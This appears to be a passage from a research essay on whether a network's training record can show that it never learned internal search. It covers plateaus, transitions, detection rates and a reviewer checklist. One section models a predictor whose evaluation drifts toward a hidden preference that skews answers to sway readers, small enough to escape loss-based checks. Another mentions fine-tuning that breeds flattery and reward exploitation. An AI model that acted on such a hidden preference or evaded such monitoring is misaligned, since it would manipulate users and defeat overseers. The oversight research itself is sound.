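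This is good evidence that a jump in performance can come from several smoothly growing parts. An induction head doesn't search, but the argument should apply to any mechanism whose parts have no other use.

### When the parts are useful separately

The strongest reply changes one assumption of the toy model. Suppose that each part also earns a small amount $e$ per unit of strength, whatever the other parts are doing. Early growth is then

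$$\frac{da}{dt} = a^2 + e$$

and the plateau lasts about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{e}}\left(\frac{\pi}{2} - \arctan\frac{0.01}{\sqrt{e}}\right)$$

| Separate value $e$ of each part | Length of the plateau |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 79 |
| 0.001 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 1.6 |

A part that earns 1% as much separately as the complete search earns is enough to shorten the plateau by 85%.

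Parts that already exist have an even larger effect. If training has already built one of the three for another purpose, the remaining two need only about 4.6 units, as in the two-layer linear network. If two already exist, the third starts growing at full speed and there is no plateau.

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, saw something similar in transformers that infer a rule from examples in the prompt. In one task, the answer depended on two bits out of ten, and the network had to work out which two. A network trained only on this task was still on its plateau after a million steps. When the researchers added one other task, the plateau lasted 26,500 steps on average, and with five others it lasted 2,300, even though each task then made up only a sixth of the training data. They attribute this to structure that the tasks share.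 (They describe it as a general tendency, since one task they tried shortened the plateaus of the others but not its own.)

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* that a strategy can even depend on parts that a competing strategy helps build. They used the character-labelling task again, but each kind of character always had the same label. The network first learned to copy the label of the matching character in the prompt, and later came to rely mostly on labels it had memorized. Both strategies use the same second-layer heads, and copying emerged quickly only because the slower memorization strategy was helping to build them.

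When the parts of search are only slightly useful separately, the plateau is shorter, but search would still form in a sudden transition. With $e = 0.01$, the toy network spends about 12.6 units below 10% of the benefit of search and then goes from 10% to 90% in one or two. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues with six tasks, the network left the plateau at step 2,300 and had learned the two-bit task by step 3,000. Because the plateau is shorter, the transition would come earlier, where widely spaced checkpoints could miss it. The transition disappears only if the parts are very useful separately or most of them already exist.

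### Which case fits real search

Many networks have much of what search requires before they start to search. A chess network has to assign a probability to every legal move, so it already represents the candidate moves and can select among them. It also needs some way to evaluate positions, because that helps even without look-ahead. It lacks a way to apply that evaluation to the position *after* a move. A first version of this helps immediately, since checking whether the opponent can take the moved piece avoids many bad moves.

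The network can then extend the look-ahead. In the Sokoban agent, the same small grids of weights lengthen a plan one square at a time, and in a construction by Ma and Sojoudi each extra layer doubles the reach. To see what the training record might look like, suppose that the $d$-th step of look-ahead is worth $2^{-d}$ and that the network only has to connect existing parts to add it. The strength $a_d$ of that step follows

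$$\frac{da_d}{dt} = 2^{-d}(1 - a_d)$$

so the network half-learns it at time $0.69 \times 2^d$. The first step comes at 1.4, the fifth at 22 and the tenth at about 710. Look-ahead gets one step deeper with every doubling of training time, and at no point does the network change from one that doesn't search to one that does.

Search can develop gradually only if each further step improves performance on the training data. The transformers that learned path merging needed a balanced set of problems, and even then they were stuck at a local minimum at first. They were also trained only on that task, so no other task helped them learn the parts of the algorithm.

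A plateau is therefore most likely in a network trained narrowly on problems that need deep search, or on data with a gap between problems that need almost no look-ahead and problems that need a lot. In a network trained to predict all kinds of text, search seems at least as likely to emerge gradually as suddenly, because proposing explanations, judging their plausibility and comparing two alternatives each help with prediction on their own. This makes premise 1 unsafe as a general rule.

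### Other routes without a visible transition

Search could also form alongside heuristics and take over slowly. If the heuristics already give the right answer on most examples, search lowers the loss only on the rest, so the pressure to strengthen it is weak. This route has the best evidence. In the transformers that learned graph connectivity, the algorithm's share of the weights grew while the heuristic's shrank. In the character-labelling network, memorized labels gradually replaced copied ones between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences. Both cases show that one strategy can displace another without a sudden switch, though neither network was shifting from heuristics to search among candidate actions.

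The training data couldn't reveal the second shift, because both strategies gave the right labels on that data. Singh and colleagues tracked the shift with a test that swapped the labels in the prompt, so that the two strategies gave different answers.

A network might also never learn search as a unit, and instead assemble it at run time from general parts. A language model might learn to list options, estimate consequences and compare two numbers because each skill is useful on its own. Given a prompt that requires a decision, it could then combine these skills to search. The weights don't change when this happens, so no checkpoint could show search forming.

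How serious this is depends on where the assembly happens. If the model writes out its options, an observer can read them, and the search isn't internal in the strict sense. If the assembly happens within one forward pass, later layers have to read the right information from earlier ones. In the induction circuit, the network had to learn this routing, which suggests that assembly within a pass would leave some trace in training. But the trace might be the formation of a general-purpose component. Researchers could explain that component correctly, as premise 3 requires, and still not realize that it was the last one the search needed. So far, this route rests mostly on argument, with no training history to support it.

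### A small change in what the search evaluates

The route that matters most for a predictor is one in which search forms for honest reasons and its evaluation changes later. Suppose a network searches over explanations $h$ of some evidence $x$ and scores them by

$$\log p(h) + \log p(x \mid h) + \kappa\, v(h)$$

The first two terms are the honest score from the earlier wet-grass example. The third adds a preference of strength $\kappa$ for some outcome, where $v(h)$ measures how much the reader's reaction to hearing $h$ would favour that outcome. The network contains goal-directed machinery unless $\kappa = 0$, in which case it only infers.

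For small $\kappa$, the preference raises the average log loss by about

$$\frac{\kappa^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(v)$$

where the variance is over the explanations, weighted by their true probabilities. Say that rain and a sprinkler are equally likely explanations for wet grass, and that $v$ is 1 for rain and 0 for the sprinkler. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the network gives rain a probability of 52.5%, and its expected loss rises by 0.00125. With $\kappa = 1$, it gives 73.1%, and the loss rises by 0.12. The cost of a weak preference is below the 0.002 by which chance alone moved the loss of a Pythia-sized batch in the earlier example. The LLC would probably miss it too, because a single direction that curves upwards adds at most 1/2.

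The same formula also gives an argument against drift. The slope of the loss with respect to $\kappa$ is $\kappa\,\mathrm{Var}(v)$, so training on honest prediction pushes $\kappa$ back towards zero as long as $v$ varies on the training questions. Drift can last only if something counteracts this correction or the correction is missing. A later stage of training that rewards answers for how people react to them would counteract it, which is one reason why Bengio and colleagues want a fixed objective with no feedback from the world. The correction would be missing for a preference that affects only kinds of questions that never occur in training.

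Nobody appears to have observed this kind of drift in a network known to search. The nearest evidence comes from the character-labelling network. When Singh and colleagues put the second layer from the end of training into earlier checkpoints, the checkpoints behaved almost as before, except those from the initial plateau. The second layer's function had therefore hardly changed after the plateau. The strategy changed because first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous item to attending to their own position, which altered what the second layer responded to. So a network can keep the mechanism that selects an answer while changing the basis for the selection. In this case, though, the selection was a simple match, and both strategies served the training objective.

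A direct test for drift would use pairs of questions that have the same correct probability but different consequences for the reader. An honest predictor should give the same probability for both. If its errors on single questions had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, averaging over 10,000 independent questions would reduce this to about 0.1 points, so a shift of 2.5 points would be obvious. However, it is hard to guess which consequences to vary.

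### Small transitions and the debate about their importance

Even if search always formed suddenly, the change could be invisible in the total loss, like the eight skills in the earlier calculation. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) derives formulas both for the sudden emergence of single skills and for the scaling law that relates the total loss to quantities such as training time or the amount of data.

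Hoogland and colleagues, the founders of developmental interpretability, addressed the concern that transitions might be too large to explain by citing evidence that learning is often local. For instance, models can reach excellent performance even when training can only adjust them within a very low-dimensional subspace. A local change is easier to explain once someone has found it, but it is also easier to miss when measuring the whole network.

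One of the programme's researchers expected transitions to range in size. The largest, such as the onset of in-context learning, change how the whole network computes, and researchers would find these first. Smaller ones would need better instruments. The researcher conceded that the programme might fail if, apart from the few large transitions, all those that matter for alignment were so small that finding them took enormous computation or very sophisticated ideas. The emergence of search that helps on rare examples could well be one of these small transitions.

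A sceptic in the same debate thought that dependence between components explained the known S-shaped curves well enough without SLT. The sceptic expected safety-relevant behaviours to be spread over many weights, and to form either without a transition or through a huge number of tiny ones that blur together. The sceptic also noted that known transitions seem to take more than about 5% of training on a logarithmic axis. In a run of a million steps, 5% of that axis is a doubling of the step count. The last doubling takes half the run, so a late development of that length would not satisfy premise 1.

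Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed the founding post by Hoogland and colleagues, called the programme one of the most interesting in the field but doubted that transitions should be its central focus. She would focus instead on generalization, meaning how a trained network behaves on inputs unlike its training data. SLT might explain generalization whether or not transitions are common, and alignment methods depend on networks generalizing correctly. Her point also applies to search, because what a search evaluates in new situations matters more for safety than how quickly the search formed during training.

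The strongest reason to keep transitions central is John Wentworth's argument that extrapolation fails at them. Researchers in the programme similarly thought that dangerous capabilities were more dangerous when they appeared in a transition, because nobody could anticipate them, though they didn't expect every dangerous capability to appear that way. Both arguments assume that someone is watching the quantity that changes. If a preference grows slowly from $\kappa = 0$, a researcher who measures $\kappa$ has plenty of warning, but one who looks only at the loss has none.

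### Gradual formation can still be detected

The claim that search must form abruptly neither implies nor follows from the claim that its formation must be detectable, though people in this debate tend to conflate the two. A sudden change can fall between two checkpoints or be hidden by averaging, and researchers can track a slow change if they know what to measure, as they did with the circular mechanism in modular addition.

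In the toy model, the benefit jumps, but the parts grow long beforehand, as the relevant weights do in the bit-string task. Mikhail Samin, commenting on the post by Hoogland and colleagues, similarly suspected that a network starts to implement an algorithm faintly, alongside its other computations, long before the algorithm is accurate enough to affect the output. Researchers who see only the final jump would then miss most of the process. Daniel Murfet found this plausible and wasn't sure that the LLC would respond early enough to detect the start. But he guessed that the transition contains the information needed to understand the new structure, so researchers would not have to follow every step before it.

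Experiments give some support to the idea that models make measurable progress during loss plateaus. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports that transformers often learn a partial solution then, such as the final carry in an addition problem, while still failing on the harder digits. Their outputs also tend to be repetitive.

Researchers could measure such progress by combining one part from an early checkpoint with the final versions of the other parts, much as Singh and colleagues combined layers from different checkpoints. In the toy model, setting $b = c = 1$ makes the benefit equal to $a$. The combined network would then get 4% of the full benefit at time 75 instead of 0.006%, and 10% at time 90 instead of 0.1%. In a real network, parts from different checkpoints may not work together as well, because the network can change how it represents the information that passes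 between them.

This method would show search growing gradually well before the jump. But it requires the parts of the finished search mechanism, so researchers can use it only on a network where they have already found search.

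## How much a smooth, explained trajectory supports the claim

Search can form gradually or in a transition too small to notice, so a training record with no sign of search can't prove that none formed. It can still be evidence against search, and the strength of that evidence depends partly on what people mean by a "smooth" record.

### Three meanings of "smooth"

"Smooth" may mean that the total loss fell without visible steps, that no structural measure flagged a change, or that some measures flagged changes and researchers explained all of them.

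A smooth total loss provides almost no evidence, because language models tend to have smooth loss curves whatever they learn. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the loss on individual held-out tokens across more than 110 training runs, using models with up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. The loss on a token typically stayed flat, fell over a limited stretch of training, then levelled off. The drop came at about the same time in independent runs. Many tokens had their drop early in training, and progressively fewer had it later. Adding up these drops reproduced the smooth decline of the total loss, as in the earlier calculation with eight skills.

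*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports the same effect with 64 artificial tasks. If 99% of runs without search and 95% of runs with search had a smooth loss, seeing a smooth loss would lower a 20% probability of search to about 19%.

A run in which no structural measure detects a change is more informative, but also suspicious. Language models with two or more layers normally form induction heads during training, so if the measures detected no change in such a model, they were probably too coarse. Barez and colleagues point out that the evidence for the LLC is largely retrospective, because researchers matched its changes to known events after training had ended. Such matches show that a detected change can be real, but not how often real changes go undetected.

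If researchers flagged several changes in a training run and explained each one, their instruments could at least detect some changes in that run. But one of those changes may have been the formation of search, which the researchers mistook for something else.

Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, is hopeful about such a record. He compares training to the development of a zebrafish embryo, whose cells specialize at a series of branching points. He argues that there are far fewer branching points than final states, so understanding the branchings may be enough to understand the whole, and that the same may be true of neural networks. But the branchings are far fewer only in the history of a single cell type. If every branching splits one type into two, 1,024 final types require 1,023 branchings, although only about ten lie on the path to any one type. A network has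 all its mechanisms at once, so on this analogy researchers would have to explain nearly as many transitions as there are mechanisms.

### An illustrative calculation

A rough calculation shows how much a clean record could be worth, where "clean" means that it contains no flagged change that researchers failed to explain. All the numbers are illustrative, not measured. Suppose that a network did learn to search. The record reveals this only if:

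- search formed through a transition (probability 0.8)
- the checkpoints caught the transition (0.9)
- an instrument flagged it (0.8)
- researchers did not explain it away as something else (0.8).

Each probability assumes that the conditions above it hold, so the chance of detection is their product:

$$0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 0.46$$

The record would therefore look clean in 54% of runs with search. Some runs without search will not look clean, because noise and pass-or-fail scores cause false alarms and some changes resist explanation. Suppose that 70% of search-free runs look clean, and that the probability of search was 20% before anyone examined the record. After a clean record it is

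$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.54}{0.2 \times 0.54 + 0.8 \times 0.7} \approx 0.16$$

So saving checkpoints, measuring them and explaining the changes has lowered the probability of search only from 20% to 16%. With a detection rate of 0.95, the probability would have fallen to about 2%.

| Assumptions | Detection rate | Probability of search after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.46 | 16% |
| Checkpoints always catch the transition | 0.51 | 15% |
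| Instruments always flag it | 0.58 | 13% |
| Researchers never explain it away | 0.58 | 13% |
| Search always forms through a transition | 0.58 | 13% |
| All perfect, except that search forms through a transition 80% of the time | 0.80 | 7% |
| All four probabilities at 0.987 | 0.95 | 2% |

Because the probabilities multiply, improving the lowest one helps most, and perfecting only one achieves little. The chance that search forms through a transition matters most in the long run, because researchers can't raise it with closer checkpoints or better instruments. If it is 0.8, a clean record leaves a 7% probability of search even when the other probabilities are 1. In a language model, search seems at least as likely to form gradually as through a transition, so 0.5 may be more realistic. A clean record would then leave a 20% probability of search, with the other probabilities at their original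 values.

The calculation slightly understates how much a clean record lowers the probability of search, because it assumes that a run with search looks suspicious only when someone detects the search. Such runs will also have false alarms unrelated to search. If these are as common as in search-free runs, a clean record lowers the probability to 12% instead of 16%, or to 15% if search forms through a transition only half the time.

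The best way to avoid depending on transitions is to add a direct test that detects search regardless of how it formed. Suppose such a test finds search 80% of the time when it is present, gives no false alarms, and fails independently of the other methods. The chance of missing search then falls from 54% to 11%, and a clean result lowers the probability of search to about 4%. Independence is doubtful, though, because the direct test and the other methods could all miss an unfamiliar kind of search.

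### Measuring how often search goes unnoticed

Nobody appears to have measured these probabilities. Researchers could skip the separate factors and measure the overall detection rate:

1. Train networks in a setting where search usually forms, and save checkpoints on the same schedule as in the run under review.
2. Confirm that each finished network searches, using a test that is not part of the procedure under evaluation.
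3. Mix these runs with search-free ones and give them all to analysts who don't know which are which.
4. Count how many searching networks the analysts miss and how many search-free runs they call clean.

If the analysts miss none of $n$ searching networks, the highest miss rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The last column of the table applies this miss rate to the earlier example, with a prior of 20% and clean records in 70% of search-free runs.

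| Searching networks, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate | Probability of search after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 14% |
| 10 | 26% | 8% |
| 30 | 10% | 3% |
| 59 | 5% | 2% |

A single miss among 30 networks would raise the highest plausible rate from 10% to about 15%.

The best-documented set of searching networks is the five Sokoban agents that Taufeeque and colleagues examined, far fewer than 30. They examined one by hand and four with an automatic method. Compared with their hand labels, the method identified the channels for box and agent movements with an F1 score of 73.7%, so it was far from perfect at finding all the parts of a mechanism it was designed around. Researchers can recognize planning without labelling every channel correctly, so this score is not a detection rate for whole networks.

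Training 25 more Sokoban agents would make the estimate more precise, but only for Sokoban agents of that design. Thirty seeds of one design can't show how often the procedure would miss search in another. There are several reasons to expect a different rate:

- **The kind of search may differ.** Bush and colleagues found that their agent's algorithm resembles a bidirectional search that extends many parts of a plan in parallel. MuZero, a well-known planning program, instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible lines of play forward from the current position. A detector designed for tree search might find nothing in the Sokoban agent.
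- **The test problems may be the wrong size.** Taufeeque and colleagues' agent trained on 10-by-10 levels. It could solve a certain zig-zag level up to a size of 15 by 15 but failed every larger version. On large levels its plans faded as they grew longer, and multiplying a few groups of weights by 1.2 let it solve zig-zags up to 25 by 25. Anyone who tested it only on 20-by-20 zig-zags could have concluded that it doesn't plan.
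- **Search may be a smaller part of the network.** In the Sokoban agent, most channels carry plans. In a language model, search might use a tiny share of the components and help with few predictions, so instruments that average over the whole network would be more likely to miss it.

Taufeeque and colleagues caution that other architectures may learn different algorithms, even for Sokoban. The known cases are also a biased sample, because they include only the kinds of search that existing tests can find. Researchers can partly correct for this by developing the procedure on several kinds of search and measuring its miss rate on a kind they left out. That rate better indicates how often the procedure would miss an unfamiliar kind of search.

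### What should count as an explanation

Careful explanations of neural networks can turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe attempts to explain small networks trained on group operations, which generalize addition. One team explained the learned algorithm in 2023. Another argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed an alternative, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. Language models should be harder to explain, since these networks were small and their task was precisely defined.

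For premise 3, an explained transition should have:

1. **A mechanism.** The explanation names the components that changed, what each one computes, and how they produce the new behaviour.
2. **A causal test.** Removing the mechanism takes the behaviour away, and adding it to a checkpoint from before the transition produces the behaviour. Random sets of components of the same size have much weaker effects. Some of the test problems should be ones where the proposed mechanism and search would give different answers.
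3. **A prediction on a new seed.** Before examining another run, researchers write down which kind of component will form, what will form before it, and what removing it will do. They should predict the order of events and not the exact step, since timing can vary a lot between seeds.
4. **A stated remainder.** Researchers report what share of the fall in loss the mechanism does not account for.

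These requirements overlap with the standards that Barez and colleagues propose for interpretability research, which include completeness, stability across seeds, and tests of whether a mechanism is necessary and sufficient. Few studies make the prediction on a new seed, because most researchers identify a mechanism in the finished network and then trace it back through training.

One way to calculate the unexplained share is

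$$U = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}}$$

where $L_{\text{before}}$ and $L_{\text{after}}$ are the losses before and after the transition, and $L_{\text{removed}}$ is the loss of the later checkpoint without the mechanism. In the small language model that Hoogland's group studied, the loss fell by 0.40 while the induction heads formed. Suppose that removing the induction circuit at the end of that stage raised the loss by 0.30. A quarter of the drop, or 0.10, would then be unexplained. The search on rare tokens in the earlier example lowered the total loss by only 0.0002, so the unexplained part would have room for 500 such mechanisms. Even if researchers explained 99% of the drop, there would be room for 20.

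Researchers should therefore also report which examples the unexplained improvement comes from. An improvement spread thinly over all text is less worrying than one concentrated on puzzles, proofs and other problems where looking ahead helps. Even on a single example, the loss can fall for several reasons. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* includes 32 tasks that each combine a component of their own with one they all share. The loss on one of these tasks fell partway when the network learned the task's own component, and fell again when it learned the shared one. Someone who explained only the first drop would have missed the shared component, and search might be a shared component too.

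The formula can also make an explanation look more complete than it is. In the toy model of search, removing the generator, the evaluator or the selector eliminates the whole benefit. Researchers who had identified only the generator, and correctly described it as representing possible moves, would calculate that nothing remained unexplained and so overlook the search. Adding the generator alone to the checkpoint from before the transition would reveal the mistake, because it would recover almost none of the drop in loss. The causal test therefore has to include adding the mechanism as well as removing it.

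### What the training record leaves out

A record covers only the training between its first and last checkpoints. If developers started from a pretrained model and have no checkpoints from its pretraining, search may have formed before the record began. Every checkpoint in the record would then contain it, and comparing them might show no change. The developers can test the starting weights for search directly, but the trajectory provides no evidence about how those weights came to be.

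Training after the last checkpoint causes a similar problem. Barez and colleagues stress that fine-tuning is itself training, and that behaviours such as flattering the user or exploiting flaws in the reward arise mainly at that stage. Existing mechanisms can also change, as when induction heads turn into the heads mainly responsible for learning from a few examples in the prompt. An explanation that was correct at the end of pretraining may therefore be wrong for the deployed model. Fine-tuning on people's reactions to a predictor's answers needs particular scrutiny because what a search evaluates may drift.

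*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) illustrates how much can change during a later stage of training. It shows Sokoban episodes from four checkpoints of reinforcement learning, including the future states the model generated and the alternative plans it rejected. On two selected three-box levels, the model failed at the first checkpoint and succeeded at the other three. On two four-box levels, it succeeded only at the last two. A few selected episodes are weak evidence, and this search takes place in the model's readable output rather than internally. But a training record that ended before reinforcement learning would include none of these changes.

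Software around a network can search without leaving any trace in the network's weights. For Leela Chess Zero, the training record covers the network but not the search program that calls it. A short program could also use an honest predictor to estimate how likely each of 1,000 plans is to succeed, then carry out the most promising one. The complete system would search for a way to reach a goal, even if the predictor contained no internal search. A claim based on the training record should therefore specify which network it covers and not extend to the product built around it.

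### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer should check the following in order, because a failure near the top can make the rest irrelevant:

1. Does the record run from random weights to the exact weights in use, including all fine-tuning?
2. Does the claim concern only the network, and has someone separately examined the software around it?
3. How far apart were the checkpoints that researchers analysed, and what is the shortest change they would have caught?
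4. Did the instruments flag changes that should have occurred in this run, such as the formation of induction heads, and artificial changes that researchers added to the data?
5. How many networks known to search did the researchers try the whole procedure on, how many did it miss, and how similar were those networks to this one?
6. Does each explained transition have a mechanism, a causal test, a prediction on a new seed and a stated remainder?
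7. Which examples account for the unexplained improvement, and do they reward looking ahead?
8. Did researchers also test several checkpoints and the final network directly for search, in case it formed gradually?
9. What probability of search remains when the reviewer repeats the calculation with measured rates, and with pessimistic guesses where nobody has measured them?

The wording of the conclusion should reflect the answers. Barez and colleagues recommend stating which part of a model an analysis covered and reporting that it found no mechanism of a given kind there, instead of claiming that no such mechanism exists. Even a record that passed every check would not justify the statement that the network contains no goal-directed machinery, since a network may be goal-directed without searching. The strongest justified statement would be something like this, with the actual figures filled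 in:

> We found no evidence that this network acquired internal search between its random initial weights and the weights now in use. The same procedure detected search in all 30 test networks known to search, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 10% for networks of that kind, though the rate for this network may be higher. We could not explain 4% of the fall in loss during the flagged transitions, and we list the examples on which this unexplained part occurred.
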